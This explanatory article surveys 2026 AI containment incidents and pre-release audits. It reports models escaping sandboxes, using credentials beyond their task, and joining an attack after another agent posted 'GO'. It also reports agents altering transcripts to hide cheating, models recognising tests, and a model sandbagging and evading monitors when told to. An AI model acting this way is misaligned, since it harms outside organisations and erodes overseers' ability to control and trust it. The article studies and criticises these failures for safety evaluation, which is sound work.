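The chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He thinks the real problem is that buyers can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. He favours a published scheme that scores each layer of a sandbox separately, from a rule the program can ignore to a barrier built into the structure of the system.

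Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. That argument is less convincing for OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox and still missed the flaws its agents found. A stricter design without the shared service would have blocked that route, but OpenAI adopted one only after the agents had shown why it was necessary.

Green asks whether sandboxing can be enough when supposedly isolated agents can influence one another. If an agent can read anything that other agents have written, its behaviour can depend on what they have done, and testing each agent alone may miss this.

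In the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some refused, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

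An agent can also influence another developer's agent. In the British tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, although nobody had connected the two agents. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on planted instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, but he knows of no case outside research.

This influence went through a message board that a better sandbox would have blocked. But closing every such channel may be very difficult. OpenAI had wiped the first board when it rebuilt the shared service, and agents found a different way to leave messages on the service the day after evaluations resumed. Many useful agents also have to read web pages, e-mails or code that other agents may have written.

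Better security alone therefore looks insufficient, but monitoring has weaknesses too. Anthropic tested its new monitors on transcripts of the three incidents it disclosed in July. The monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which block actions before they run, catch such behaviour reliably. Watching the network traffic, as the British institute did, doesn't depend on what the model writes about its surroundings.

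OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these evaluations. This suggests that people using the released product face a much smaller risk, but these safeguards don't help evaluators who have to remove them to measure what a model can do.

### Failures that nobody has counted

Incident reports don't show how often containment works. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. In its wider search, the rate was about one in 120 million, which is about 2,500 times lower, even though the two searches found nearly the same incidents. Neither rate measures how reliable the isolation was, since many of the transcripts presumably came from runs with no open connection. Measuring that would require the number of runs in which a model could have got out,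 which Anthropic hasn't published.

The nearest thing to evidence of successful containment comes from Anthropic's own sandboxes. The company searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out to reach a forbidden outside system. It did find that models had used several configuration mistakes, but without harming anything outside.

At OpenAI, tens of thousands of agents took part in the July evaluations, and about 1,200 used the message board. The rest may never have looked for a way out of the sandbox, or may have solved their exercises without needing one, so these figures don't show that the sandbox contained them.

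It is even harder to know what everyone missed. OpenAI's agents drew attention by crashing a service, and the British institute noticed a surge of data. A quieter agent might have gone unnoticed. Green notes that outside investigators keep finding more traces of agent activity on public websites.

The transcripts are not fully reliable either. Some of OpenAI's agents worked on ways to alter the record of their own actions so that the scorer wouldn't see how they had cheated. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. They saw no sign that the agents were trying to fool people, but an altered record may still mislead an investigator.

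Their inquiry was also narrow, covering mostly a single week in July and excluding the earlier training incidents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

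## Audits of frontier models before release

Before an AI company releases a leading model, it audits the model and usually publishes the results in a document called a system card. Because the model is a real product, nobody has ground truth about what is in it. The company has to decide whether to release the model based on its tests, and outsiders have to judge how strong that evidence is.

Anthropic automates much of its auditing by having one AI act out situations and another score the model's behaviour, as in Petri. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 of these sessions on about 1,150 scenarios and gave the model working computers inside sandboxes, according to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's card. Anthropic also runs white-box checks of the model's internal activity and invites outsiders to run their own tests.

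One weakness of these audits is that the auditor and the judge are often models closely related to the one they examine. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that agreement between such models may only reflect shared assumptions. The essay concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

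### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, was the company's first to use mechanistic interpretability, which aims to identify what the activity inside a network represents. Sonnet 4.5 did better than earlier models on many measures of good behaviour and was also much better at recognising tests. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions* reports that the model's replies showed it recognised the test in about 13% of automated test transcripts. In one, it told the auditor, "I think you're testing me".

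Anthropic wrote in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card that the model "would generally behave unusually well" after noticing that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found that it recognised tests more often than its predecessors.

This alone doesn't prove that suspicion caused the good behaviour. A situation that looks like a test may also be one where any model would be careful. Anthropic therefore tried to remove the suspicion and see what changed. The method resembles honesty steering, but researchers subtract a pattern instead of adding one. The pattern *v* is the average difference in internal activity between prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, and they subtract some multiple *α* of it from the model's activity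 *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − *α* × *v*

Anthropic used patterns of this kind and features from sparse autoencoders. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in the same tests, so at least part of its good record depended on whatever the patterns represented.

The pattern *v* may represent more than suspicion of a test. If it also represents a general wariness of fake or manipulative material, subtracting it could make the model careless for reasons unrelated to being watched. Subtracting almost anything from a network's activity can also damage the network, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of subtracting a random pattern of the same size.

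When Anthropic ran a similar experiment on another Claude model, the model mentioned tests less often but misbehaved about as much as before. The model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, which would be good news. Or it may still have suspected a test in a way that the patterns did not capture.

Sometimes a model recognises a test so easily that the results aren't worth reporting. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of three scenarios meant to tempt the model into crimes such as blackmail. The model often wrote that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic assumed that it also suspected this when it didn't mention it.

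### How often models suspect a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count the transcripts in which a model mentions that it might be being tested. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, so Anthropic now also has an AI investigator review each audit transcript, using interpretability tools to examine the model's internal workings. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's suspicion to a particular choice it made.

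*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares four models by this measure, and Claude Mythos 5.2 had the highest figure, at 43%. The older figure for Mythos Preview comes from hugobowne's *Overview* of its card.

| Model | Share of audit transcripts | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | About 13% | Replies that showed awareness of a test |
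| Mythos Preview | About 29% | Private consideration of whether it was in a test |
| Opus 5 | 32% | Awareness that shaped a choice |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | Awareness that shaped a choice |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | Awareness that shaped a choice |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Awareness that shaped a choice |

The last four figures, which are more comparable than the full set, suggest that awareness has risen. Because the definitions changed, the table doesn't show that it has more than tripled since Sonnet 4.5.

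*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before. In its written reasoning, the model named Apollo and METR and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps set to tempt a model into misbehaving.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test but hardly estimates how this changes what the model does. Even the direction is uncertain. A model that thinks someone is testing its honesty has a reason to be honest. But Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation seems to have made it more willing to attack real companies. Suspicion of a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in real use, depending on what it thinks the test is for.

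### What a clean audit supports

Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times on tasks drawn at random from real use, and it never does anything seriously wrong. By the rule of thumb used for the payroll program, three divided by the number of clean tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious failures is below about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model 10 million times, that limit still allows about 3,000 serious failures. Lowering that number to three would take 10 million clean runs.

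The limit applies only if the test runs resemble real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make sure results reveal much about a model's behaviour outside the settings in which people test it. Auditors also deliberately choose many scenarios that are likely to provoke bad behaviour. A clean result on those is more impressive than one on ordinary requests, but nobody can use it to calculate how often the model will behave badly in public use.

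Evaluation awareness can weaken the result much further. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 runs gave the model a chance to do serious damage, and it recognised 190 of them as tests. Only the other ten show how it behaves when it thinks the damage would be real. Even if all ten were free of harmful behaviour, that would be compatible with a rate of harmful behaviour as high as 26% in such situations.

The same problem arises when an auditor wants to know whether a model has some dangerous disposition at all. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it does. A harmless model would pass her audit 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that couldn't recognise the audit would pass 20% of the time. After a pass, she should lower her estimate to about 2.3%. But if a dangerous model could recognise the audit and therefore pass 90% of the time, she should lower her estimate only to about 9.5%.

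Redwood Research argues that if models often notice audits and can hide their aims when they do, developers shouldn't expect to catch a model with bad aims. It suggests measuring how well models can hide their aims, because this determines how much trust a clean audit deserves. OpenAI has since published some results of this kind, and they were not reassuring.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. To see how it behaved on realistic work, the company ran it on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

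Realistic tasks are a sensible response to evaluation awareness, because a model has less reason to suspect a test when the work looks ordinary. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never tried to get round the tool's automatic reviewer, while Sol tried 5% of the time. This result is weaker evidence if Astra had few chances to try.

OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put anything incriminating there. When researchers told Astra to sandbag on tests without getting caught, it succeeded. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that it saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

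These findings make the halved number of flags harder to interpret, because a fall in flags is clear evidence of better behaviour only if the monitors are still equally good at detecting misbehaviour. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and they caught 40, Astra would get half the flags for only 20% less misbehaviour. There is no evidence that this happened, and OpenAI's monitors can read a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

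*GPT-6 Astra*, a review on LessWrong, questions whether all of the model's better-looking behaviour is good news. It also doubts OpenAI's claim that the loss of monitorability has little or nothing to do with "recurrent depth", a technique new to the company's models. The term generally means passing activity through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more work before it writes anything.

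OpenAI concludes that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", but acknowledges in the full card that evaluation awareness limits how far the results generalise. The comparison also doesn't establish whether Sol was aligned well enough to begin with, and Sol was among the models that broke the rules in the British tests that summer.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its autumn model under two names on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations.

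Part of the audit resembled Siren, Anthropic's test of whether agents leave weakened sandboxes. Most of Siren's 1,800 or more scenarios could be solved only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design also tested Mythos 5.2 before release.

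The improvement is large, but Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A comparison of two other models suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't fully explain the improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores in the behavioural audit (36% and 35%), but Opus 5.5 used things from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1. This evidence is weak, because the awareness scores were measured in different scenarios from the sandbox results.

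Anthropic put the risk of dangerous behaviour in high-stakes situations at "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument behind this word as eight claims. One is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports that claim with four others:

- Experience with earlier models makes it unlikely.
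- Experiments with deliberately bad training make it somewhat unlikely.
- The way Anthropic trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The audit of these models makes it unlikely.

The four reasons are each moderately good, and together they could make a very strong case if they were independent. But two of them overlap, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models comes partly from the same sort of audit. If a model family behaved well whenever it noticed a test, that would undermine both. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

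For each new model, Anthropic describes only what has changed in the argument. Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly, which weakened several claims, including the one about the audit, but Anthropic judged that the conclusion still held by a wide margin. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that a company that considers one small change at a time may dismiss each one and keep an argument long after it stops being believable.

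In a research post that November, Anthropic wrote that when it calls a model safer than the last, it means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

Internal tests sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but in late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

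A failed test of this kind is stronger evidence than a pass. If a model has some reason to behave well when it suspects a test, and still oversteps, evaluation awareness can't easily explain the result. OpenAI also gave up a product because of the decision, which suggests that its tests were more than a formality. The decision doesn't show how many models with the same fault would have passed.

### What the cards had said before the incidents

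The incidents of 2026 allow a rare comparison between audits and what models did to real systems. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the audits, which mostly cover finished products. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so no pre-release audit would have covered it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* claims, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally.

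Anthropic had seen behaviour like this before. Early versions of Mythos Preview escaped from sandboxes, collected credentials and covered up their actions, though the final version did this much less. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Its internal activity indicated that the model represented these actions as not allowed. Anthropic had therefore found the right kind of fault but underestimated how serious it could be.

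Anthropic's overall risk ratings were more reassuring than these details. On 24 July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's view that Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5, posed "very low" alignment risk. Anthropic staff found the first three incidents the same day. In August the company raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low", and in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The rating was still "low" in September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

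In the British tests with live internet, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, as Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a plausible range from about 11% to 35%. At that rate, 20 such runs would have a 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Anthropic's audits missed it because they hadn't reproduced the situation in the British tests closely enough, so more audit runs would probably not have helped.

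Realistic test conditions are hard to reproduce safely. A hacking exercise connected to the internet is realistic because it can hurt real people. Since the incidents, Anthropic has paused many evaluations that give models internet access. This protects outsiders, but auditors have to use imitations, which a model may recognise.

Anthropic and the British institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in this setting. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested. Suppressing that awareness in both old and new models could help settle the question.

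Reviewing records of real work avoids part of the problem. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases where Claude had worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. Reviews like this can only find a fault after the model has acted on it.

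### Letting outsiders in

Outside testers usually get a model for a short time before release and have to rely on the developer for much else. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. METR's report on the model's abilities included results that Anthropic supplied.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an outside auditor.

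Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. An auditor who might lose a larger contract has a reason to be lenient, even without pressure from the company.

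Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except users' data, legal matters and details of the models' design. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but it can ask METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand.

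OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can get unfinished models, source code and training data, and can talk with researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements give them less access than Altman had promised.

Apollo's assessment directly addresses the weaknesses of ordinary audits. Six people will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Astra's results make it seem doubtful that OpenAI could detect this reasoning.

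OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its report, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo removes something, it may explain how the removal affects the report. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

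Conversations between outside evaluators and a company's employees depend on the employees feeling free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors. If Apollo began when the agreement was signed, its four months will end in March 2027.
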